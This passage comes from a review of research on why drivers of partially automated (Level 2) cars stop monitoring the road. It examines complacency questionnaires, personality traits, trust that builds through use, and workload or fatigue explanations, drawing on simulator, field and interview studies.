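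The two subscales had a correlation of only 0.14, so people's eagerness to use automation is a weak predictor of their willingness to monitor it. This is evidence against assuming that keen users of Level 2 systems are likely to monitor them poorly. The workload subscale had a correlation of 0.54 with the 1993 scale, compared with 0.05 for the monitoring subscale, which suggests that the older questionnaire mostly measured attitudes to using automation.

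To see whether the new scale predicted anything, the researchers asked the same respondents to imagine being very busy in five situations, such as riding in a self-driving car or flying a passenger jet on autopilot. Respondents then said how often they would monitor the system, from never to constantly. Only the monitoring subscale clearly helped predict their answers. The paper's abstract gives its correlation with the answers as −0.42, but the tables show that this is a regression coefficient and that the plain correlation is −0.38. The subscale therefore explains about 14% of the differences between people, not about 18%. People who thought monitoring less worthwhile said they would do less of it. At one point the paper states the reverse, that high scorers were less complacent, but this does not fit the wording of the items.

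By comparison, the 1993 scale correlated at −0.08 with the same answers, and a general tendency to trust machines correlated at −0.15. The new subscale is therefore the best of these predictors. Whether its correlation is large enough to be useful for choosing drivers depends on how common poor monitoring is.

The larger problem is that the subscale predicted only what respondents said they would do. A respondent who has just said that watching automation is a waste of time will probably say, a few minutes later, that he would not watch it much. Because the two answers are nearly the same, 0.38 is not especially high. Most respondents would also have had little basis for imagining how they would fly a jet, since their experience was mainly of everyday automation such as in-car navigation.

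Merritt and colleagues acknowledge that people may monitor more when the danger is real, which would narrow the differences between them and weaken the correlation. They also say that clear rules might override individual differences. A car that alerts drivers whenever they look away for five seconds might make trusting and suspicious drivers behave more alike.

Their scale also assumes that a person who is complacent about one machine will be complacent about others, an assumption they describe as untested. Radley objects that generic wording can hide differences between technologies, including different levels of automation in cars. Someone might reasonably ignore a dishwasher while it runs and still watch a car closely. If attitudes vary that much between machines, a questionnaire about "automation" measures an average that may not apply to driving.

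Merritt and colleagues recommended testing the revised scale against eye movements or the time people take to notice a failure. Literature searches have found no later study that compares the revised scale with real monitoring, in cars or anywhere else. Even so, *MORPHEUS* (2025), a framework for human factors in cybersecurity, includes both scales among its measurement tools.

### Boredom, slips and mental ability

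Boredom proneness is a plausible alternative, since watching a machine that hardly ever fails is boring. Bhana's *Correlating Boredom Proneness and Automation Complacency in Modern Airline Pilots* surveyed 273 pilots at a major US airline and found that those more prone to boredom reported more complacent practices. The correlation of 0.499 in the paper is between boredom proneness and how bored the pilots said they were, not between boredom proneness and complacent practices. The pilots also reported their own complacent practices, so part of the relationship may come from some pilots being more frank than others about their failings.

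Experiments Bhana reviews give boredom proneness better support because they measured performance. In one, scores on the boredom scale predicted performance on a vigilance task. In another, performance declined much sooner in boredom-prone people than in others. The trait may therefore help indicate how long someone can monitor well, which would matter more on a three-hour motorway drive than on a short trip to work.

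The evidence that everyday cognitive failures predict complacency is weaker. Prinzel describes an experiment in which absent-minded people did as well as others on vigilance tasks but found the work more demanding. Prinzel suggests that they may become complacent later, once the extra effort has used up their resources. This is possible, but it would mean that the questionnaire on cognitive failures mainly measures strain and is only a secondary measure of missed signals, if it measures them at all.

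Prinzel's *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction* (2002) reports an experiment with 30 people in which those who were confident in their own abilities generally performed better and had lower complacency scores. Under high workload they did worse, because they kept doing the tracking task by hand when they could have passed it to the automation. Selecting confident people would therefore have helped or hurt performance depending on the workload.

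The broadest evidence comes from *An Investigation of Aptitude Requirements for Human Operators in Human-Automation Interaction* (Brady, Shermadou and colleagues, 2020), a meta-analysis for the US Air Force that combined correlations from earlier research and analysed monitoring separately from multitasking and from overall performance. The researchers concluded that cognitive skills such as working memory, the ability to hold and use information for a short time, are important to performance. For personality, the results suggested moderators, conditions that strengthen or weaken personality's relationship with performance.

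Brady and colleagues give the example of a personality trait that affects performance through stress during multitasking, and so might matter less in a job with little multitasking. This is relevant to Level 2 driving, where the driver's only official task is to watch. A trait that predicts poor monitoring among people with two other tasks, as in the 1993 experiments, may not predict it for a driver with none, though it might once the driver picks up a phone.

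The evidence linking working memory to complacency is not entirely consistent, as some experiments have found no link. Attention control, the ability to keep attention on a task despite distractions, may be a better predictor. It has predicted how accurately people make decisions with automated aids, even after accounting for working memory. But deciding whether to accept a machine's advice is a different task from watching an uneventful road for an hour. Brady and colleagues list the use of monitoring tests in selection as a subject for future research. This seems more promising than another attitude questionnaire, because people cannot pass an hour-long monitoring test by giving the answers they think are wanted.

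### Traits among drivers

Research on drivers has mostly looked at attitudes, reported habits and tiredness. Nordhoff, Stapel and colleagues (2023), in *Do driver's characteristics, system performance, perceived safety, and trust influence how drivers...*, surveyed people who used Level 2 cars extensively. More neurotic drivers, meaning those more inclined to worry and other negative emotions, trusted the automation less and felt less safe with it. Extraversion made no difference to either attitude, and age had no significant effect. The researchers could not test openness, conscientiousness or agreeableness, because their ten-item personality questionnaire did not measure these reliably. This is a large gap, because conscientiousness is arguably the trait one would most expect to matter when supervising automation, which is dull work.

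These results concern attitudes. In the same survey, drivers who trusted the system more also said they were more inclined to do other things while it was on. The survey did not observe anyone's driving, so it does not establish that calm drivers use their phones more because they trust the car more. A driver who admits to reading messages might do so only in stationary traffic. Respondents also said they rarely switched the system off when they noticed they were bored or sleepy, so even drivers who know they tire easily may not act on that knowledge.

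*Fatigue and Secondary Media Impacts in the Automated Vehicle* (2023) reports a driving simulator experiment that tested fatigue proneness in 180 students aged 18 to 30. They drove by hand, with automatic speed control, or with full automation. In the last five minutes, everyone drove by hand, and a slow vehicle pulled out in front of them. Drivers who had described themselves as prone to fatigue became more tired during the drive, whatever their level of automation. The researchers had expected automation to affect these drivers most, but it did not.

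The result is not very surprising, since one of the questionnaire items is about drowsiness after several hours at the wheel. More importantly, the trait's connection with safety is weak. Automation slowed the drivers' braking without making them more tired, while tiredness went with poorer lane control. A Level 2 system keeps the car in its lane, so it would hide that sign of tiredness for as long as it worked. The experiment also tested Levels 0, 1 and 3 but not Level 2, and the drivers who had full automation did not have to supervise it.

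Experience does not reliably prevent complacency either. Merritt and colleagues cite studies that found complacency in experts as well as novices. Years of driving may make people better at spotting hazards but no more willing to look for them while the car drives.

None of these driving studies links a personal trait to missed failures in a Level 2 car. The evidence on missed failures comes mainly from small groups doing simulated flight tasks. To test the view directly, researchers could give new owners the monitoring items, and perhaps an hour-long monitoring task, before their first drive. They would then record where the owners looked in two different Level 2 cars over several weeks, and stage a few failures on a test track. If some people are prone to complacency, many of the same drivers should do badly in both cars, and their scores before the first drive should have predicted this.

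## The view that complacency is learned from a system that works

On this view, drivers become complacent over weeks of using automation that works. That would explain why the same driver might watch the road closely in March but answer email at the wheel in May, a change that a lasting trait can't easily explain. If so, the best predictors of complacency are how much the driver trusts the particular car and how long they have used it.

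### How a driver learns to look away

The process starts with trust. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of automation trust in drivers’ visual distraction during automation*, distinguish a general disposition to trust machines from trust that depends on the situation and trust learned about a particular system. People can learn to trust a system before they use it, for example from its reputation, and they keep learning as they use it. The general disposition is close to the trait that complacency questionnaires are meant to measure. The learning view is mainly about what people learn after the first drive.

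Trouble-free use is weaker evidence of safety than it feels. If a commuter has made 300 trips without a failure, the system could still fail on as many as one trip in 100, at the usual 95% confidence level. For someone who makes ten trips a week, that would be one failure every ten weeks on average. Few drivers would calculate this, and after 300 good trips most would probably conclude that the system is safe.

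As a driver's trust rises, looking at the road seems less worthwhile. Watching is dull, and almost every check confirms nothing is wrong, while a phone nearly always has something new. The driver may let each glance away last a little longer than the one before, without ever deciding to stop supervising.

Very little then corrects the habit. For example, if a system needs the driver to step in once every 5,000 miles, and his pattern of looking would make him miss one in ten of those hazards, he will miss one every 50,000 miles on average. If he drives 10,000 miles a year with the system on, he has about an 82% chance of finishing his first year without missing any, and his record will then look the same as that of a driver who never took her eyes off the road.

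Even the failures that drivers catch may not make them more careful. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an interview study of Tesla Full Self-Driving users, quotes a driver who had taken over several times and found that afterwards "it wasn't as scary anymore". This driver had learned that they could handle a takeover when they noticed the failure in time. Drivers who generalize from that experience may become too confident about failures they don't notice in time.

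### Trust and where drivers look

If this account is right, drivers should check the road and the system less as their trust grows. In *Keep Your Scanners Peeled*, Hergeth and colleagues (2016) gave 35 people in a driving simulator a visually demanding task to do while the car drove itself. People who reported more trust in the automation checked on it less often. Rising trust over the session also went with less frequent checking, which is closer to what this account claims. But the simulated car was highly automated, roughly Level 3, so participants could legitimately attend to something else, and checking less often was not necessarily complacent.

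Zhang and colleagues also measured whether drivers missed anything. They recruited drivers in Dalian, China, none of whom had used an automated car, and analysed data from 48 of them. They used a questionnaire to divide these drivers into a high-trust and a low-trust group. Each driver then sat in a simulator for 30 minutes while the car drove along a monotonous motorway and a tablet in the middle of the steering wheel played either a variety show or the news. Every 20 to 100 seconds, a picture of a pedestrian appeared at the side of the screen, and the driver had 2.1 seconds to brake.

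The high-trust drivers responded in time less often. Trust accounted for about 17% of the variation in accuracy that the other factors in the experiment did not explain, and for about 12% of the variation in both reaction time and how long people watched the video. These are respectable effects for a questionnaire that people fill in before driving.

The link between trust and looking at the road was weaker. Over the full half hour, trust accounted for about 6% of the variation in time spent looking ahead, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.117), while the choice of video accounted for about 15%. In the first ten minutes, high-trust drivers looked ahead about 27% less than the others. Zhang and colleagues call this difference significant, although its p-value of 0.060 is slightly above the usual threshold of 0.05.

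By the last ten minutes, the two groups no longer differed clearly in accuracy, and the gap in trust was smaller after the drive than before it. Wary drivers might have learned to relax, or the change could be a statistical effect, because groups chosen for extreme scores tend to move closer together when they answer again. The drivers had never used such a car, so their trust at the start could not have come from using one. The experiment supports trust as a predictor but provides little evidence about where that trust came from.

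Cai, Demir and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes*, report a result that fits this view less well. Their 34 participants drove a simulated Level 3 car with no other task to do, then rated their trust in it from 1 to 7. While the automation was on, drivers with very high trust spent more time looking at a tablet beside them. But trust did not predict how long drivers looked at the road and its surroundings. More trusting drivers looked outside slightly more, but the difference was well within the range of chance.

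Cai and colleagues interpret looking at the tablet as a shift towards secondary tasks. This is doubtful, because the tablet displayed the speed limit, upcoming roadworks and how well the car could perceive its surroundings. Someone who reads that display is arguably monitoring the system. The researchers also asked about trust only once, after the drive, so they could not tell whether trust changed where people looked or whether looking away without consequences raised the trust they reported.

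### Why trusting people do not always monitor less

A broader review, *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024), also found that the correlation across people between trust in automation and dependence on it was "quite low" on average. Patton and Wickens point out that trust is an attitude and dependence is behaviour, so different things can influence each of them. *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention*, a NASA paper that pools results on trust and gaze, describes findings on the link between trust and attention as scarce.

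Surveys of people who own Level 2 cars show similar results. *Perceived safety and trust in SAE Level 2 partially automated cars* (Nordhoff, Stapel and colleagues, 2021) analysed 1,137 questionnaires, though only about 640 respondents answered most of the questions about trust and behaviour. Trust was high, with 89% saying they trusted the car to keep its speed and distance. But trust correlated only weakly (0.21) with doing other things at the wheel, and accounted for about 4% of the differences between people in how much they did so. The researchers had expected a statement about monitoring the car most of the time to group with their trust questions, but it did not, so people who trusted their cars did not consistently report watching them less.

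These weak correlations do not refute the learning view, because they compare different people and the view is about how one person changes over time. Suppose that between her first and eighth weeks, Anna's rating of her trust in the car rises from 2 to 3 out of 5, and the share of time she looks away rises from 10% to 20%. Over the same period, Ben's trust rises from 4 to 5 and his share rises from 5% to 15%. Both look away more as their trust rises, even though in each of those weeks Ben trusts the car more than Anna does and looks away less.

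If many drivers are like Anna and Ben, a single trust questionnaire will be a poor way to choose between them, but a rise in one driver's trust could still be a useful warning. Detecting that rise would require asking the same driver repeatedly or inferring trust from eye movements, which Hergeth and colleagues suggest might become possible. In *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, Bailey and Scerbo (2007) considered task complexity and experience with the system alongside trust. This seems sensible because all three can change over a driver's first months with a car.

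### A month with Pilot Assist

The best evidence on change over time comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AgeLab. They lent Volvo S90 sedans to volunteers around Boston for four weeks each and filmed them driving. The cars had adaptive cruise control and Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system that adds lane centring and requires the driver to keep a hand on the wheel. The volunteers were free to use either system or neither.

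Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021) reported in *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* that the longer the first ten drivers used Pilot Assist, the more likely they were to handle electronics or take both hands off the wheel. With adaptive cruise control alone, they were no more disengaged than when driving by hand. Cruise control usually works too, so reliability alone may not be enough to make drivers look away if they still have to steer.

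The size of the change is less certain than the headlines suggested. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) first reported that signs of disengagement more than doubled over the month. IIHS later found errors in how the researchers had coded the video, and after they recoded it, the increase was more than threefold. According to the correction, drivers were also 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as they were at the beginning. But in a later analysis of the same drivers, a figure of about 17 compares Pilot Assist with manual driving. Compared with the first two weeks, the odds of driving hands-free rose nearly tenfold, and the share of time spent driving hands-free rose from 0.5% to 6.2%.

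*Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) includes that analysis and adds two more groups, for a total of 29 drivers. Group A is the original ten. The table gives the share of motorway driving time that drivers spent doing something else that needed their eyes and hands, such as eating, grooming or using a phone. Hours are group totals.

| Group | Period | Hours with Pilot Assist | Distracted, driving by hand | Distracted, with Pilot Assist |
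|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | Weeks 1–2 | 1.6 | 12.1% | 5.7% |
| A | Weeks 3–4 | 1.0 | 16.8% | 18.8% |
| B (10 drivers) | Weeks 1–2 | 2.4 | 12.8% | 7.4% |
| B | Weeks 3–4 | 0.6 | 9.6% | 24.7% |
| C (9 drivers) | Weeks 1–2 | 18.0 | 15.2% | 31.8% |
| C | Weeks 3–4 | 7.9 | 18.7% | 33.7% |

Groups A and B behaved much as the learning view predicts. In the first two weeks they were distracted less often with Pilot Assist than when driving by hand, presumably because they were still wary of it. In the last two weeks their distraction while using Pilot Assist more than tripled. Group A handled their phones more and took their hands off the wheel, while group B hardly ever let go of the wheel but spent far more time on things like eating and grooming.

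These increases are based on very little driving. Group B's figure for the last two weeks comes from 0.6 hours with Pilot Assist, or less than four minutes per driver. For group A, the 95% confidence interval for the change in the odds of distraction runs from a slight fall to an elevenfold rise. Group B's interval excludes a fall but is even wider, from 1.2 to 15.8 times. Group A also became more distracted when driving by hand, so part of the change may have come from getting used to the car or the cameras.

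The study also recorded drivers' activities, not where they looked. A driver eating a sandwich may watch the road throughout, so the percentages do not measure monitoring lapses.

### Whether the Volvo drivers learned it

A fixed trait cannot explain why the same person is more distracted in the fourth week than in the first. But it could make a group appear to change if different members use the system at different times. Suppose half the drivers in a group are never distracted while using the automation, and the other half are distracted 20% of the time. If they all use it for equal periods, the group is distracted 10% of the time. If the careful half then stop using it, the group's rate rises to 20%, even though no driver has become more distracted.

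Part of the increase may have come from cautious drivers who stopped using the system. Use of Pilot Assist fell in every group, and Reagan and colleagues say that some group A drivers tried the system cautiously and decided against it, which probably accentuated the contrast with manual driving. The published percentages are for whole groups, so we cannot tell from them how much of the increase came from these drivers and how much from drivers who changed.

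Group C is harder to explain. These drivers were distracted almost a third of the time with Pilot Assist in the first two weeks, and this hardly changed in the last two, so they seem to have brought the behaviour with them. But they were only slightly more distracted than the other groups when driving by hand, and people who simply can't leave their phones alone should have been much more distracted. If a trait is responsible, it must be one that appears mainly when a machine is driving.

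Group C drivers may also have learned quickly. They averaged two hours with Pilot Assist in the first two weeks, while group A drivers averaged about 16 minutes in the entire month. At that rate, a typical group C driver matched group A's monthly average in about two days. If drivers learn from hours of use rather than weeks of ownership, group C could have finished changing before the study's first measurement period ended. An analysis of their first few hours of use could test this.

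Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* that group C's high exposure to roads where the system performs well may have encouraged distraction almost immediately. Earlier work had not led them to expect this. In the 2024 report, they also cite an on-road experiment in which drivers who had experience with adaptive cruise control took on more secondary tasks when using partial automation. Trust learned with one system may therefore carry over to the next. That can't fully explain group C's behavior, since most of the group had never driven a car with adaptive cruise control.

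The groups differed in other ways too:

- Group A drove the cars before any software updates. Group B drove them after an update that seems to have kept the automated steering engaged more continuously, and group C after another that made the warnings to hold the wheel more insistent.
- The researchers' training for groups A and B emphasized the system's limits. For group C, it emphasized the benefits.
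- The researchers recruited group C by weekly motorway mileage, and groups A and B by how often and how long they commuted.

The three groups differed in too many ways to tell which difference mattered. The change in training is a particular problem for the learning view, because a driver who has just heard about the benefits of Pilot Assist from a researcher may trust it on the first day, before learning from experience that it works. In IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), Reagan says the team "couldn't say for sure" that the software explained the differences.

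A single driver can also distort the results of a group this small. In the last two weeks, one member of group C, who sometimes steered with a leg, accounted for 87% of the group's hands-free driving with cruise control. The data from the 29 drivers are reasonable evidence that people do more unrelated tasks while driving with Pilot Assist on, and that some come to do so within weeks. But the data don't show how common this learning is, or how many drivers would have behaved the same way from the start.

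### What Tesla drivers said

A better test of whether complacency is learned or a trait would have the same people supervise a system that works well and one that doesn't. Tesla unintentionally came close to this in 2022, when many of its customers had both standard Autopilot, intended for motorways, and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta, an unfinished version that also drove on city streets. Nordhoff, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta*, interviewed 103 Tesla drivers between February and June 2022, 82% of whom had both systems.

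Forty-six of the 103 drivers described complacency with Autopilot, but the researchers counted none who described it with FSD Beta. One driver said, "I have gone 44 miles without looking up on Autopilot." Another was comfortable looking away for 15 to 20 seconds on familiar roads to answer an email. Twenty-five drivers said FSD Beta increased their workload, and 19 said it made driving more stressful. One reported 43 takeovers in an 11-mile round trip.

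The contrast also appears within individuals. One driver with almost three years of Autopilot experience would look away from a straight, clear road for a couple of minutes, and estimated giving Autopilot 80% of normal attention and FSD Beta 200%. If complacency were mainly a lasting trait, people should have been complacent with both. Similarly, people in the 1993 experiment monitored automation better when its reliability varied than when it stayed constant.

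The comparison has several weaknesses, however. People had used Autopilot for an average of 27 months and FSD Beta for eight. They used the systems on different kinds of road, and city streets demand attention whatever the software does. Tesla had given early access to FSD Beta to drivers with high safety scores, among others, and had told them not to become complacent. All of the evidence is self-reported, and a single researcher sorted it into categories. Forty-seven of the interviewees said Autopilot made them more aware of their surroundings because they no longer had to concentrate on staying in the lane.

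Individual drivers' accounts give evidence both for and against this view. One driver admitted trusting Autopilot too much at first, but realized after hitting debris on the road that paying attention was still necessary. Most drivers never receive such a correction. But the driver who answered email for 15 to 20 seconds at a time had "always done that even without a Tesla", and used to read a newspaper on a phone in a Honda Civic. The habit predated Autopilot, though Autopilot may have made it more comfortable.

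### As the software improves

If drivers watched FSD Beta closely because it kept making mistakes, they should watch it less now that it makes fewer. The signs of this are mostly anecdotal. A journalist at Electrek, an electric-car news site, has tested every version of Tesla's software and wrote in 2026 that version 14 is good enough to "make you stop paying attention". TechSpot reported the same year that owners were letting the system do more of their routine driving, including on crowded city streets, although it is still Level 2. Neither report includes data on where drivers look.

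The interviews in *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* are more mixed. Supervising the system became easier with time, and one user knew "what it's going to do most of the time" but stayed alert for exceptions. The same person sometimes switched it off "just to stay sharp". Others used it only where they expected it to do well. One avoided city streets because it made worse decisions there, and another turned it on only for a stretch of road it was known to handle.

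Choosing easy roads is sensible and probably prevents some crashes. But a driver who does so sees even fewer failures than the system's overall record would suggest, which should speed up the learning that leads to complacency. Reagan and colleagues offered much the same explanation for group C.

Software updates can also make a driver's learned trust out of date. Some users in the 2026 interviews said that new software changed how the car behaved and that they needed time to adjust. Suppose a driver has learned over six months that the car always slows for a certain bend. An update may make the car better on average but worse at that bend, and the driver will probably still trust it and look down there out of habit.

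Tesla has also changed how closely the car monitors the driver. According to the Miami Herald, early users of version 14.3.3 found that it gave fewer alerts when they looked away. If these drivers now watch the road less, they may have learned to trust a better system, or they may just be getting fewer reminders. Researchers could separate these explanations by changing the driving software for some owners and the alerts for others, and recording where both groups look.

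## The view that lapses come from workload and time on task

On this view, monitoring lapses come from the task itself, and almost anyone who did it for long enough would have them. Even a driver who distrusts the car and intends to watch it may miss a stopped lorry after an hour on an empty motorway. If the view is right, a car could predict lapses from the driver's current workload, or just from how long the system had been on, with little information about the driver's character or history.

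### Too much to do or too little

Psychologists disagree about what makes monitoring hard. One explanation, which fits the 1993 experiment, is that other tasks compete for the driver's attention. If that is the only cause, monitoring should recover as soon as the other tasks end, however long the drive has lasted.

Others attribute lapses to *underload*, meaning that supervising the automation demands too little of the driver. In Young and Stanton's theory of malleable attentional resources, a driver's capacity for attention temporarily shrinks to fit an easy task and may then be too small when the task suddenly gets harder. If so, capacity should shrink within minutes, and giving the driver more to do should reduce the loss.

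On the overload account, monitoring can overload drivers even when the car drives itself. People who have to watch continuously for a rare signal tend to find it hard and stressful, and this effort is thought to use up attention faster than the mind can restore it. If so, monitoring should get worse over a drive, and do so faster when there is more to check. Rest breaks should improve monitoring, and extra work, which supporters of the underload account would recommend, should make it worse.

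The two accounts partly overlap. In *Underload on the Road*, McWilliams and Ward (2021) reviewed 20 studies of driver vigilance under automation, several of which attribute lapses to *passive fatigue*, the tiredness that comes from a long spell of doing very little. (Active fatigue comes from sustained heavy demands.) They argue that concentrating on a dull task drains attention, so a driver can start out underloaded and end up depleted. They found no consensus on whether passive fatigue or mind-wandering causes the decline in vigilance. Both seem to slow people's responses and make them blink more.

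Competing tasks may be part of the same sequence, since a bored driver is likely to pick up a phone. But a second task doesn't always hurt. *When Context Dominates* (2026) compared drivers who only monitored the automation with others who also held a conversation or did a memory exercise, and found that how well they took over depended mainly on the hazard, not the extra mental load. The paper's explanation is that a structured task may keep a passive driver engaged. This presumably applies more to talking than to email, which also takes the driver's eyes off the road.

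### Forty minutes in the fog

Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018), in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, asked people to watch for hazards during a 40-minute drive in a simulated automated car. As the drive went on, participants detected fewer hazards and responded more slowly. They also rated the work as demanding and stressful, which one would not expect from people with too little to do.

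The same researchers then varied how much there was to watch, in an experiment that Rice University (2019) publicized. Sixty licensed drivers, averaging just under 20 years old, supervised a simulated Level 2 car at 60 mph on a straight rural road in fog. About 5% of the cars stopped at intersections stuck out 15 inches into the driver's lane. The automation could not detect these cars, so the driver had to press a button in response to them. Each stopped car was in view for a third of a second.

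A stopped car appeared every two seconds for half the drivers and every four seconds for the others. Within each half, some drivers knew which side of the road to check because the cars alternated between left and right. The side was random for the rest.

Drivers detected fewer hazards as the drive went on, and most of the decline came between the first ten minutes and the second. Detection was also worse when cars appeared more often and when drivers could not tell which side to check. The rate of cars accounted for about 22% of the variation in detection that the other factors left unexplained, and uncertainty about the side accounted for about 9%.

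Part of the decline over time may come from the practice drive, in which hazards were about twice as common as in the main drive. Drivers may have started the main drive expecting too many hazards and pressed the button too readily, and their false alarms fell as it went on. But they also became worse at telling dangerous cars from safe ones, which a change in expectations cannot explain.

The researchers concluded that overload probably causes the decline. The result does count against a simple underload account, on which the busier drivers should have done better. But the conclusion goes further than the evidence in two respects:

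- Overload should make performance decline faster when there is more to check. Detection fell by about 20% in the hardest condition and 6% in the easiest, but with 15 drivers in each condition this difference was not statistically significant. The busier drivers clearly did worse overall, which is not the same as tiring sooner.
- Even the easiest condition was very busy. Its drivers inspected 600 cars in 40 minutes, with a hazard every 75 seconds on average. Nobody could sell a Level 2 car that failed that often. If attention shrinks when almost nothing happens, this experiment never gave it the chance.

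The gap between laboratory and road is a general problem. Cabrall and colleagues (2016) found little overlap between the vigilance decrement and the tasks researchers have used to study vigilance in driving.

A later experiment gives underload more support. In *Driver Vigilance Decrement is More Severe During Automated Driving than Manual Driving*, Greenlee, Delucia and Newton (2024) had some people steer while looking for the badly stopped cars, and others supervise a Level 2 system. Over time, those supervising the system raised more false alarms and became less able to tell hazards from safe cars, while the manual drivers' detection did not change. If effort uses up attention, the manual drivers should have declined faster because they had to steer as well as watch, unless steering refreshes attention. Yet the two groups rated the task's overall workload similarly, so those ratings could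 not have been used to tell which group was getting worse.

*Mind the road* (2025), a simulator study with 28 participants, found a weaker version of the same pattern. Responses to hazards did not slow significantly overall, but they slowed slightly over time under partial automation and stayed fairly stable in manual driving.

### The same motorways, three conclusions

Biondi, McDonnell and colleagues (2023) looked for the decline in real traffic in *Vigilance Decrement During On-Road Partially Automated Driving Across Four Systems*. People drove a Tesla Model 3, a Cadillac CT6, a Volvo XC90 and a Nissan Rogue, by hand and with the Level 2 system on. The researchers measured vigilance with the *detection response task*, in which a driver presses a button as quickly as possible in response to a small light, tone or buzz, usually every three to five seconds. They divided the responses into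 eight consecutive periods and found that performance worsened more over time with the system on.

This is probably the best on-road evidence for a vigilance decrement in Level 2 cars. But the same laboratory published two other analyses, apparently of the same drives, with different conclusions.

Lohani, Cooper and colleagues (2021), in *No Difference in Arousal or Cognitive Demands*, analysed 71 drivers aged 21 to 64, none of whom had used partial automation before. They found no significant difference between manual and automated driving in heart rate, variation between heartbeats or response times to the buzz. Time had no significant effect either. Strayer, Cooper and colleagues (2020), in *Driver's Arousal and Workload under Partial Vehicle Automation*, found slower responses under automation, at 486 milliseconds against 474 in manual driving. But they took this as a sign that drivers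 were paying slightly more attention to the road and so had less to spare for the buzz.

Averages can hide a trend. For example, if manual response times stay at 480 milliseconds while response times under automation rise steadily from 465 to 505, the averages differ by only 5 milliseconds, even though the driver using automation is 25 milliseconds slower by the end. This might reconcile Biondi and colleagues' findings with those of the two studies that compared averages, but it does not explain why Lohani and colleagues saw no effect of time. The choice of statistical model may matter, and an effect that depends on that choice is probably small.

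The design would also have tended to hide a decline. Each session lasted about 20 minutes, with a short break before the next. A researcher sat in the passenger seat, and the drivers were new to the technology. The results therefore provide little evidence about an experienced owner who is alone in the car for three hours.

Biondi and colleagues also found the slowest responses in the Volvo and attributed the differences between cars to the design of their interfaces. Automation itself is unlikely to have caused these differences, because in Lohani and colleagues' figures the Volvo also had the slowest average response in both age groups when people drove it by hand. However, the differences between cars were not significant in that analysis.

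Other on-road studies are also inconsistent. McWilliams and Ward describe one in which 22 drivers responded more slowly under partial automation, especially in the second half of the session, and had lower heart rates. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025), a meta-analysis, lists another in which 30 drivers responded more slowly with automation on, but their responses became faster over time.

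### A change within five minutes

Fatigue can't easily explain a loss of attention that appears almost at once. Solís-Marcos, Galvao-Carmona and Kircher (2017), in *Reduced Attention Allocation during Short Periods of Partially Automated Driving*, looked for such an early loss by recording the brain activity of 20 people during six simulated drives of about five minutes each. Three drives were manual and three were partially automated, in random order. A tone sounded every second, and drivers pressed a button when they heard a higher-pitched tone, which was one in five.

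Solís-Marcos and colleagues measured the P3, a peak in the brain's electrical activity roughly a third of a second after a tone that the listener has to pick out. A larger peak usually means that the tone received more attention. The P3 was smaller during the automated drives, even though drivers rated them as less demanding and so should have had more attention left for the tones. The researchers suggest that the drivers' attention had shrunk or that they were making less effort, as underload theories predict.

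The P3 also shrank from the first drive to the last, whether or not the car was steering, and the drivers felt sleepier. Underload may therefore start within minutes, with fatigue adding to it later.

But the drivers still answered more than 98% of the tones correctly in every condition, and the experiment did not test whether they could take over in an emergency. A smaller P3 could also have a different cause. Vasta and Biondi describe an on-road study by Figalová and colleagues that found the same reduction under Level 2 and interpreted it to mean that supervising the car left drivers with less spare attention than driving it manually. The lower ratings of mental demand in the 2017 study favour underload, but it is not possible to tell from the brain response alone whether drivers had less attention available or were giving more of it to the road.

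### Why measures of workload disagree

Nobody can observe workload directly, so researchers infer it from signs that have other causes as well.

| Measure | Usual sign of high workload | What complicates it |
|---|---|---|
| Detection response task | Slow or missed responses | Drowsiness also slows responses |
| Pupil size | Wider pupils | Changes in light affect eye-tracking |
| Heart rate | Faster beats, with less variation between them | Talking, smoking and caffeine |
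| Brain activity | Weaker alpha waves, or a smaller response to a sound | Head movements disturb the signal, and a smaller response may mean low effort |
| Self-report | High ratings on a questionnaire | Drivers have to remember how they felt |

The difficulty is clearest in the detection response task, where a slow response could come from a driver who is busy with the road, nearly asleep or daydreaming. Only the first is monitoring well. Because of this ambiguity, Strayer and colleagues could see slower responses as reassuring while Biondi and colleagues found a vigilance decrement.

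The task may also change what it measures. With a buzz every three to five seconds, a driver responds 12 to 20 times a minute, which makes the drive less monotonous than ordinary motorway driving. McWilliams and Ward warn that this could keep drivers from becoming underloaded, though other researchers think the task adds no real burden.

Researchers disagree about what alpha waves indicate. Strayer and colleagues expect them to weaken when a driver is visually engaged and strengthen with drowsiness. Vasta and Biondi associate stronger alpha waves with both fatigue and greater workload. Researchers could therefore draw conflicting conclusions about workload from similar recordings.

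The most common workload questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index, on which people rate demands such as mental effort and time pressure. They usually complete it after the drive, so it cannot show when the workload changed. NASA did not design it for supervising a car, and *AV-TLX for measuring (mental) workload while driving AVs* (2025) proposes an adapted version. Ratings can also contradict performance. In an on-road study of 16 drivers listed by Vasta and Biondi, they responded more slowly to the detection task under Level 2, which suggests more workload, but reported less workload.

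These conflicts don't seem to come mainly from unreliable instruments. Lohani, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable but multi-dimensional cognitive demand in operating partially automated vehicles*, tested how consistent each measure was when the same 71 people drove on four occasions. On a scale from 0 to 1, consistency was 0.96 for alpha waves, 0.80 for heart rate and 0.69 for response time. But the measures hardly agreed with one another across drivers. Heart rate correlated at 0.03 with alpha waves and −0.04 with response time, and alpha waves correlated at 0.26 with response time. Lohani and colleagues conclude that "workload" covers several different things, which no single measure captures.

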